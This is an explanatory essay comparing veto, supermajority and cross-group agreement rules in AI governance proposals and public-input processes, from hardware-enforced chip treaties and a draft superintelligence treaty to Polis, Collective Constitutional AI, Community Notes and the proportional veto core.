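Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", consider AI chips with a built-in security processor that can check and restrict what the chip does. Under an international agreement, such chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. The rules would be part of the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The chip would accept a new version only if enough members of the agreement had signed it with their cryptographic keys. As long as the security held, no country acting alone could remove the rules from chips it already owned.

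In the simplest version, the agreement names a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, and an update needs all their signatures, so each approver has a veto. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Aarne and Petrie argue that rules would then change only in response to a genuine international consensus about a risk, and that no group could use the chips to promote its own political goals. However, a new restriction has to satisfy the approver most willing to take risks, and with more approvers, it is more likely that at least one tolerates a lot of risk.

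The same veto can keep strict rules in place. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident after which states ban nearly all large computations and then add exceptions over time. If every exception needed every signatory's approval, the most cautious signatory would determine how quickly the ban loosened. As in Gilbert's speed limit example, a high threshold for change makes the first version of a rule matter more.

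### How many votes a state needs to block an update

The main alternative to requiring named approvers is to require k of n votes for an update. States could hold different numbers of votes, and a large company might bargain for some of its own.

Suppose there are 100 votes. Three major powers have 20 each, and all other states share the remaining 40.

| Votes needed for an update | Votes that can block it | Can one major power block it alone? |
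|---|---|---|
| 67 | 34 | No |
| 80 | 21 | No |
| 81 | 20 | Yes |

Aarne and Petrie write that a state can block an update alone if it has n − k votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass. It needs one more than that. If an update needs 80 of 100 votes and a power with 20 opposes it, the other 80 votes are enough to pass it. The power has a veto only if the threshold is at least 81. At that threshold, any group of smaller states with 20 votes between them can also block an update, so a weighted vote that gives each major power a veto may give one to many other combinations of states.

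Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto under either system. Without one, other states could agree on rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. They might do this because of a political dispute, or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules. They add that the power to overrule a single state could be useful if that state was becoming too powerful. States might accept this power, they suggest, if they were unsure which of them it would be used against.

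This is a prediction about bargaining, like Weingast's case for constitutional guarantees, and it offers little to a country that neither makes AI chips nor develops leading models.

### What happens when the rules expire

In most of the political cases, deadlock kept the old rules in force, but the designers of these chips have to choose what happens in a deadlock. To make sure everyone installs the latest rules, each version would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip whose rules had expired would lock down.

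If renewing the rules also took every signature, one approver could threaten to shut down the world's AI chips unless it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a lower threshold for extending the current version. With three approvers, the options are as follows:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Approvers who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 3 of 3 | Any 1 |
| Extend the current rules by majority | 2 of 3 | Any 2 |
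| Extend the current rules with one signature | 1 of 3 | Only all 3 together |

Both extension rules can be abused. If one signature is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If two signatures are required, two approvers could threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this kind of pressure as a way to win stronger safety rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

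A chip could also fall back on a permanent set of baseline rules when its current version expires. These rules would allow any computation below a certain scale, and Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. States might then accept an agreement without a veto, because the worst outcome would be less severe. But the baseline would be hard to build into early versions of the technology, and major states would probably still object to being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

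A veto would be most dangerous if held by a state that had found a way around the rules. That state could remove the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign any update, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer followed.

Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement in which states only verify one another's compliance would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. They illustrate this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and if it doesn't, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

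W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 percent. When states only verify compliance, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, so p stays fairly close to one-half. If the other side's chips are still locked, the violator can build a longer lead, which raises p. The conclusion depends heavily on how much states want to win. If W is 2, the limit on p falls to 56 percent.

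### A treaty with two veto holders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

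The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires monitoring and approval for those above 10^22. It also bans some AI research and requires all but small clusters of AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body handles the details under a Director-General whom the council appoints.

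| Decision | Who can make it | What happens if the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to limits on training, chip clusters or research | Director-General, for 30 days | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Other changes to technical definitions and safeguards | Technical body | Either country can veto the change |
| Amendment to the treaty | Executive Council, by consensus | The existing text stays |
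| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Executive Council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |

The other countries in the treaty have no vote on any of these decisions. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment that the US and China both support takes effect even if every other member opposes it. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that the treaty can adapt faster if few governments have to agree. The council could admit more members, but each would also have a veto.

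Leaving the treaty is also hard. A country must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face "protective actions", which can include military strikes, if it appears to be developing superintelligence. A country outside the council therefore could not vote on the rules, and it would lose those clusters if it left.

The treaty has no end date, so the ban would last until both the US and China agreed to lift it. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They want a ban that can last for decades if making superintelligence safe takes that long. This is deliberate entrenchment, and whether it is wise depends mainly on whether they are right about the danger. If they are wrong, either the US or China could keep the ban in place long after most other governments wanted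 to end it.

The vetoes might protect the limits less well than this suggests. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would once have taken 27 times as much computing. The research ban is meant to slow this trend, and the Director-General can lower the limit if it continues. But after 30 days either the US or China could restore the old limit. The rule would then stay the same while the models it allowed became more capable, which is the kind of drift McGann describes for laws with a high threshold for change.

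Either the US or China could also use its veto over surprise inspections to protect its own sites. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the control of nuclear weapons, where countries with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting the US and China run their own intelligence operations to check compliance. It also allows a member to take protective action first and face the council's review afterward. If the council cannot agree to inspect a suspected site, the remaining options may be more dangerous than an inspection.

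### An international AI project modeled on Intelsat

Countries could build advanced AI together instead of banning it. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organization Forethought looks for lessons in Intelsat, an international organization that countries founded to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought considers Intelsat a neglected alternative to the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose technology, would probably have mostly commercial uses rather than military or scientific ones.

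A second Forethought piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, turns this into a tentative proposal with draft treaty text. It argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposal also tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

How well a treaty could restrain the leading country would depend heavily on voting weights. If that country had 52 percent of the votes, it could make every decision alone under simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need support from others to pass anything, but it could still block any new limit on its own power. A high threshold would therefore protect the other members only if the founding treaty already contained the limits they needed.

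### A committee that needs five votes to say no

Sahoo and colleagues want to keep AI research out of weapons and abusive surveillance. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments have little effect because nobody has the authority to refuse. They propose an "institutional veto" over the transfer and use of research that would leave scientists free to study and publish what they like. Universities could write the veto into their licenses, and funding agencies could make it a condition of grants.

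One example is a university committee with eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any member, any professor or an outside community representative can start a review. The committee has 30 days to decide and must publish its reasons. A veto requires five of the eight votes.

Blocking a project here needs more agreement than letting it through. If the committee splits four to four, the project goes ahead. The result would be different if the same committee needed five votes to approve a project, or if it needed everyone's consent, as an update to the chip rules would:

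| Rule for a committee of eight | Votes needed to stop a project | Votes needed to let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes to veto | 5 | 4 |
| Five votes to approve | 4 | 5 |
| All eight votes to approve | 1 | 8 |

The committee can veto a project only by majority vote, so no single member or group can stop one alone. This fits poorly with another part of the proposal, which would give veto authority directly to the communities most exposed to military AI. The two community representatives would need three more votes to block a project. A real veto for those communities would require a different rule, such as one that lets their representatives block a project by themselves or one that scales each group's veto power to its share of the population.

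The example also differs from one of the proposal's main models, the boards that review medical research on human subjects. Researchers cannot begin a study until such a board approves it, whereas a project before the example committee continues if the committee reaches no decision. Letting projects continue by default suits a committee whose members worry most about blocking harmless research. Requiring approval first makes more sense if they worry more about irreversible harm, such as handing a surveillance tool to an abusive government.

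Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use such a committee to suppress research that embarrasses it. Their safeguards include a short list of grounds for a veto and an appeals board that can reverse decisions based on errors of fact or procedure. The committee would also review every veto once a year, but the sample rules do not specify how many votes are needed to lift one. A tied committee would leave a veto in place if lifting it takes five votes, but would end it if renewing it takes five.

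They also argue that some risk of abuse is better than the present lack of control. Their simple mathematical model adds little support for this, since it assumes that any veto is fully enforceable. One university's veto would not stop a company from getting similar technology elsewhere, and the proposal notes that institutions that show restraint lose money and influence to those that don't. It therefore calls for large funding agencies to impose the same condition on many universities at once.

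### A simulated vote on a shared rule

These proposals are untested, but a recent pilot simulation compared several voting rules. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) studies organizations that use the same published rule, such as a safety standard for spacecraft parts, and have private evidence that it is wrong in some of their own cases. In the simulation, three parties with different private records voted on changes to one shared rule.

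Majority voting let through a change that harmed one party, because the two unaffected parties voted for it. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, and the last one adopted stayed in force.

Unanimity had other problems. In one conflict, the only change that all three parties accepted broke as many cases as it fixed. One party could not see the harm because the change fell in a gap in its records. When the records contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases, or 16 percent.

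Vetoes also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's secret limit as 37, when the true value was 38. States voting on chip rules could face a similar problem if their objections showed rivals what they planned to do with their chips.

This is one author's small test on synthetic data, with no people or governments involved. It shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they would be in a real institution. O'Hare also does not report how often majority voting passed harmful changes, so the 16 percent does not show that unanimity makes more mistakes than majority rule.

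O'Hare responds to these failures by dropping the vote. Each party may add exceptions to the rule, but only for its own items, and can withdraw them later without affecting anyone else. A neutral body checks each exception before accepting it. This removes the need for a veto where the parties' cases are separate. The method worked less well when all three parties needed the same correction, because each had to discover it from its own records, and two methods that pooled everyone's records were more accurate. The neutral body would need a set of test cases that no party had chosen, and O'Hare knows of no application where such a set exists.

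## Rules that require agreement across groups: Polis, Collective Constitutional AI and Community Notes

In O'Hare's simulation, majority voting let through a change that harmed one party, while unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct change. Cross-group agreement rules can avoid both problems by accepting a proposal only if people in different opinion groups support it, an approach researchers often call bridging. A large group then cannot win by numbers alone, and no individual has a veto. Anthropic tried such a rule in 2023 to choose principles for an experimental AI model, and the social media platform X uses one to decide which corrections readers see under a post.

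### How Polis scores a statement

Anthropic's experiment used Polis, open-source software for large consultations. Taiwan had earlier used it to gather public views on regulating Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit statements for others to vote on. Polis groups participants with similar opinions and identifies statements with high agreement in every group.

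*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis sorts people into groups in three steps. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software first fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which their votes differ most. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups people who are close together on the map. The groups depend only on votes, so Polis does not need to know anyone's age or party.

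To score a statement, Polis estimates each group's rate of agreement and multiplies the rates:

p₉ = (A₉ + 1) / (N₉ + 2) for each group g

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ for k groups

A₉ is the number of people in group g who agreed, and N₉ is the number who voted at all, including those who passed. A pass therefore lowers the score just as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 smooth the rate, which keeps a handful of votes from counting too much. A group with no votes yet gets a rate of one-half, and a group with a single vote in favor gets two-thirds instead of 100 percent. Smoothing makes little difference in large groups, so we can leave it out of an example.

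Suppose three groups contain 80, 15 and 5 percent of the participants:

| | Group of 80% | Group of 15% | Group of 5% | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree | 90% agree | 20% agree | 86.5% | 0.162 |
| Statement B | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% | 0.216 |

Statement A has far more support, but B ranks higher. Even if everyone in both larger groups agreed with A, its score would rise only to 0.2, because the product cannot exceed the lowest rate. With 1,000 participants, the 40 members of the smallest group who do not support A are enough to keep it below B, which gives that group something close to a veto.

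The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that a single small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members are united against it. The project, which is the nonprofit that maintains Polis, wants small groups to have this power as a protection against the "tyranny of the majority". But a small group cannot make a statement score well on its own. A statement that all of its members agree with scores only 0.04 if 20 percent of each of two larger groups agrees.

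Multiplying the rates can also favor a small group, because Polis can score a statement that most of the larger group does not support above one with a majority in both. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that 60 of the 100 support. A statement supported by 60 percent of each group scores 0.36, while one supported by all 30 members of the smaller group and 30 of the other 70 scores 0.43.

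Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest agreement rate among the groups as the score. But *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which applies that rule, acknowledges that the rule ignores the groups' sizes and is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment".

### Drawing the groups

A small group has this power only if the software classifies it as a separate group. If Polis merged the groups of 15 and 5 percent in the example, 72.5 percent of the merged group would agree with statement A and 60 percent with B. A would then score 0.65 and B 0.36, so A would win even though nobody had changed their vote.

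*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis can report two to five groups, and it reported two in about three-quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a number. The software starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result can depend on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually to a higher number. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, but he could not reproduce the reported groups from the data that Polis exports, so a minority may be unable to check why Polis did not count it as a group.

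The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. The choice of method can matter a great deal. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to a survey on the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. Forty-seven percent of voters, from across the political spectrum, approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but Polis ranked him 11th of 12 because of how it had drawn the groups.

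Their alternative divides people in many ways instead of using a single set of groups. To score a statement, it splits people by whether they approve of each other statement, checks how well the scored statement does on both sides of each split, and averages the results. Both versions they tested put Bayrou first. Both were also more reliable when many votes were missing, as is usually the case on Polis. In a simulation of how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis ranking sometimes ran opposite to the ranking from complete votes.

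This method makes the result depend on which statements are on the list, and the organizers have a lot of influence over the list. In Gelauff's data, the typical organizer wrote 23 statements before voting opened, and in about half of the conversations participants' statements stayed hidden until the organizer approved them. The software also selects which statements each person sees. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write in *Polis* that it favors statements that are new, help place participants on the map or are likely to build consensus. Under the formula Gelauff describes, a statement with ten agreements and no other votes gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A statement that the first few voters dislike may therefore have little chance to find supporters.

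### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants, who had to know something about generative AI, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

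The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that training on principles could not implement, which left 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as there were in the principles Anthropic was using for Claude at the time. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723.

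With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85 percent of each group agrees. Even if the larger group is unanimous, 28 percent of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, can keep a statement out by withholding agreement. The cutoff would have been much harder to reach if Polis had found more groups. With five, a statement would have needed agreement from about 94 percent of each.

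The legal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. Every statement that reached the cutoff had a majority in both groups, but many others with majorities in both groups did not reach it. For example, a statement with 80 percent support in each group would have scored 0.64, which is below the cutoff.

Some statements, such as one proposing that AI should be an ordained minister, failed because hardly anyone liked them. Others failed because the groups disagreed, including one that would have put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Even with both left out, a model still has to answer questions in which liberty and the common good conflict. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to settle conflicts between principles and left such trade-offs to the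 model. Its answers on points where the public could not agree therefore depended on the rest of its training, which the developer controlled.

Seven of the 21 example statements the researchers supplied came from Anthropic's existing principles, but these needed the same score as any other statement, so the existing rules lacked one advantage that such rules usually have. About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, though the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

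Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who compared them saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model was more willing to answer factual questions that conspiracy theorists dispute, such as whether the moon landing was fake, but it more often declined to give political opinions. These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity. However, the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

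### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI asked the public for input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts instead of voting on the Spec's text. The prompts covered subjects where people might reasonably want different things.

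An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matched their views, because the model had also learned from data about human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

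Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, focusing on preferences that many participants shared. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI was less willing to change the Spec's highest-level rules. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

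One reason not to follow the rankings automatically was that someone judging a single answer about politics cannot see the risk that a permissive rule would help people run mass persuasion campaigns. But if the reviewers did nothing, the existing text stayed in force, and no number of participants could overrule them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that helps "keep humanity in control" of AI behavior. The participants did give feedback, but they had no control over the decisions.

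### How Community Notes decides what to show

X's Community Notes, by contrast, uses a cross-group rule to decide which notes the public sees, without company review. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Simple majorities originally decided which notes were helpful, but the platform replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026).

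Unlike Polis, the algorithm does not sort people into separate groups. It places each rater on a scale of viewpoints, which it infers from their past ratings. Its basic model predicts how a person will rate a note:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates the values that best fit all the ratings. If people on one side of the scale like a note and people on the other side do not, the note's slant mainly explains the ratings. If people on both sides like it, only a high helpfulness value can explain the ratings.

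Suppose viewpoints are either −1 or +1, and leave out the baseline and the raters' generosity. One note gets helpful ratings from 90 percent of the 900 raters at +1 and 10 percent of the 100 raters at −1. A second note gets helpful ratings from 70 percent of the raters on each side. The first note has more support overall, 82 percent against 70, but its helpfulness value is only 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1. The second note's value is 0.7.

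The threshold for publication applies to this helpfulness value, so no fixed percentage of favorable ratings guarantees publication. Until a note gets a verdict, its status is "Needs More Ratings" and only volunteers can see it. If it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful", X shows it to everyone. The algorithm updates verdicts as new ratings arrive, so a published note can later disappear, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

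X never shows most Community Notes to the public. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9 percent never got past "Needs More Ratings", so X showed at most about 12 percent of them. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours for notes in general.

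The program also seems to be running short of raters. The share of notes that reach "helpful" status has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but ratings per note fell by 35 percent. The total number of ratings therefore barely grew. This makes it hard to know how many notes fail because the two sides disagree and how many because too few people rate them.

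The notes that do appear seem to reduce both engagement with misinformation and its spread, according to research cited in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). But much of that benefit depends on speed, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) warns that a false post may do most of its spreading before a note reaches cross-group agreement.

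### Who gains when no note appears

If volunteers cannot agree, the post stays up without a note, which helps its author and anyone who wants others to believe it. As with the filibuster, people who want to prevent a change can do so by withholding their agreement. This is a good result when the post is accurate and the proposed note is misleading, since a simple majority might have published the note. But Nudo and colleagues cite research finding that readers never see the accurate notes written for most misleading posts that have one. They also cite a study with synthetic data in which a small minority of bad actors could suppress reliable notes.

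All volunteers can formally take part on the same terms, but those with the most time and the strongest views have the most power to block or publish a note. Nudo and colleagues analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that roughly 20 percent of the raters gave 80 percent of the ratings. The most active raters were more politically polarized than the rest. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without some of these raters, different notes appeared, and removing a few dozen people was often enough to change the result.

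Another problem is that facts can be politically divisive. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking in several languages, notes that bridging favors subjects people can agree on and may neglect clearly false but contentious claims. A false claim about an election might do more harm than a mislabeled photograph of a storm, but one side may have a strong reason not to rate the correction as helpful.

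### Common ground and existing rules

Supporters of requiring agreement across groups argue that it finds positions people can accept across political divides, and that these are more useful than narrow victories. The Collective Constitutional AI experiment found more common ground than many people might expect. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Nudo and colleagues cite research showing that people across the political spectrum trust community notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used the Community Notes method and the lowest rate of agreement in any group to find shared positions among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

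*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether statements win support across groups by being vague. In four Polis datasets, it found that statements with support from both sides were no more ambiguous than others. Still, the public constitution from 2023 includes instructions that few people would vote against but that give a model very little guidance, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or the one with "the most good qualities".

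Chooi and colleagues object that Polis and Remesh protect only the groups the system has identified, so people who share an important interest but are spread across several groups get no special protection. They instead favor the proportional veto core, which gives every possible coalition a veto in proportion to its size.

Requiring agreement across groups can also keep an existing principle in place even if it would fail as a new proposal. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a principle already in a model's constitution. As a new proposal, it would score 0.36, below the 2023 cutoff of 0.723. But if everyone else wants to delete it, a proposal to do so has 10 percent support in the first group and 60 percent in the second, for a score of 0.06, so the principle stays. A developer could avoid this by periodically rescoring the whole document, so that old principles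 need the same support as new ones. The developer would then have to decide how the model should behave when neither a principle nor its opposite passes.

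## Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

Polis protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that doesn't require identifying groups in advance. Any set of voters who agree about what they dislike can rule out a share of the options roughly equal to their share of the electorate. The options that no set of voters can rule out form the proportional veto core.

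### Ten voters and eleven statements

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a 1978 procedure that Moulin built on. The list of options contains one proposal from each voter, plus the status quo. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. Ten voters start with eleven options, so one is left at the end.

Suppose ten people are choosing a rule for a shared AI model from eleven statements, numbered from the most permissive (1) to the strictest (11). Seven of them prefer lower numbers and three prefer higher ones. The three veto the three statements they like least, 1 to 3, and the seven veto the seven they like least, 5 to 11. That leaves statement 4, the fourth choice of the seven and the eighth choice of the three. Under simple majority rule, the seven could have imposed statement 1, the last choice of the other three.

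In general, a group of k voters out of n, choosing from m options, can rule out

⌈m × k / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten voters and eleven options this comes to exactly k. With 100 voters and eleven options, ten people can rule out one option and nine people can't rule out any.

A group whose members all dislike a statement can block it only if they also agree on a large set of statements that they all like better. In the example, three people need eight such statements.

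This protection can deny the majority its first choice. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 of 100 people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and the other 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can rule out a and the 60 can rule out c, so b wins even though most people prefer a. They think this makes sense for choosing a meeting time that most people can attend, but less sense for choosing a president, because 60 percent of the public would then oppose the president's initiatives.

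### No built-in status quo

A supermajority rule protects whichever minority likes the current policy. Suppose six of the ten people prefer permissive statements, four prefer strict ones, and the current policy is statement 11.

| Rule | What the four can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Nothing | Statement 1 |
| Seven of ten votes to change the policy | Keep statement 11 indefinitely | Statement 11 |
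| Proportional veto | Rule out statements 1 to 4 | Statement 5 |

Under the proportional veto, four people can block their four worst outcomes but cannot impose their favorite. They would have the same power if they preferred permissive statements instead. The rule is neutral in May's sense because it treats the current policy like any other option.

This also means a popular policy has no special protection. With ten voters and eleven options, one person who ranks the current policy last can remove it, even if the other nine rank it first.

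### Why some option always survives

The striking procedure gives a short proof that no set of vetoes can eliminate every option. If n voters start with n + 1 options and each in turn strikes their least favorite of those remaining, one option is left, called w.

Suppose a group of k voters could block w. They would all have to prefer the same n + 1 − k options to w. But w was still on the list whenever one of them struck an option, so each of them struck something they liked less than w. The k struck options and w all lie outside the preferred set, so the list would have at least (n + 1 − k) + k + 1 = n + 2 options, one more than it has. Therefore no group can block w. Moulin extended the argument to other numbers of voters and options by making several copies of each voter and each option.

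He also showed that a proportional veto is the strongest veto power that treats voters equally and always leaves at least one option. If each of three equal groups could strike two of five options, together they could strike all five.

The order in which voters strike options can change which ones survive, which gives some voters an arbitrary advantage. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this with "veto by consumption", in which all voters wear down their lowest-ranked remaining options at the same speed until one is left. The core often contains several options. When Ianovski and Kondratev simulated ten voters with random preferences over eleven options, the core contained an average of 36 percent of them, or about four. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among the options in the core by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

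### The Habermas machine

Chooi and colleagues want to use the proportional veto core in AI systems that look for common ground. Their main example is the Habermas machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system does this four times. The participants then rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one of them. The participants can criticize that statement, and the system drafts revised statements for another vote.

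*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants, in groups of at most five. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and often moved closer to each other's views. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would.

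Chooi and colleagues object that this describes an average and guarantees nothing to any particular minority. If one statement would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, the Schulze method selects it, so a slim majority can get its way however strongly the rest disagree.

In one example, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The insult wins under the Schulze method, because the method is designed to keep duplicates from affecting the result. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than 1 percent of the voters could block the insult if all its members preferred the neutral summaries.

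The designers could replace the Schulze method without rebuilding the rest of the system. According to the follow-up article, a different voting rule could give minorities more weight. But no voting rule can correct a bad prediction of what someone wants. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. If a model predicts their preferences wrongly, it may use their veto against a statement they like.

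### Finding a statement that no group can block

A language model can write a practically endless number of statements, so a group's veto can't be a fixed number of them. Chooi and colleagues measure it against a probability distribution instead, such as the statements a model tends to write in response to a particular prompt. A group with a share t of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer other statements that make up more than

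1 − t + ε

of the distribution. The tolerance ε makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, an infinite list might have no survivor. If everyone preferred higher-numbered statements and the numbers never ended, the whole population could always block one statement in favor of the next. With a positive ε, the survivors make up at least that share of the distribution.

Their algorithm draws a large sample of statements, asks a randomly chosen person to remove their least favorite, and repeats this with other random people until one statement is left. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure risk of at most 5 percent, their formula gives about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions, whether the group is a town or a whole country.

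Sampling an acceptable statement is much easier than identifying it. With the same tolerance and risk, a sample of 30 statements is enough to contain one. But Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of samples and questions needed to identify it must grow with 1/ε² in the worst case. Opinion polls need large samples to tell a narrow lead from a narrow deficit for the same reason, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed.

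Few people could pick their least favorite of 10,800 statements. The algorithm can instead use comparisons between two statements, but it would need about 58 million comparisons. Realistically, AI models would have to answer on people's behalf.

Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write a statement for each. They gave each voting method only 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored the statement each method chose by the smallest tolerance at which no group among all 100 voters could block it, so zero is the best score.

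| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Borda count | 0.75% | 0.23% |
| Schulze method | 1.08% | 0.40% |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.65% | 4.60% |
| Language model given only the topic | 1.03% | 0.93% |
| Language model given the 20 statements and the rankings | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| Random choice | 6.09% | 1.08% |

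Veto by consumption should do best here, because the score measures what it is designed to achieve. The Schulze method did worse but was usually close, while plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. The lack of a guarantee in unusual cases is therefore a stronger reason to replace the Schulze method than its average performance.

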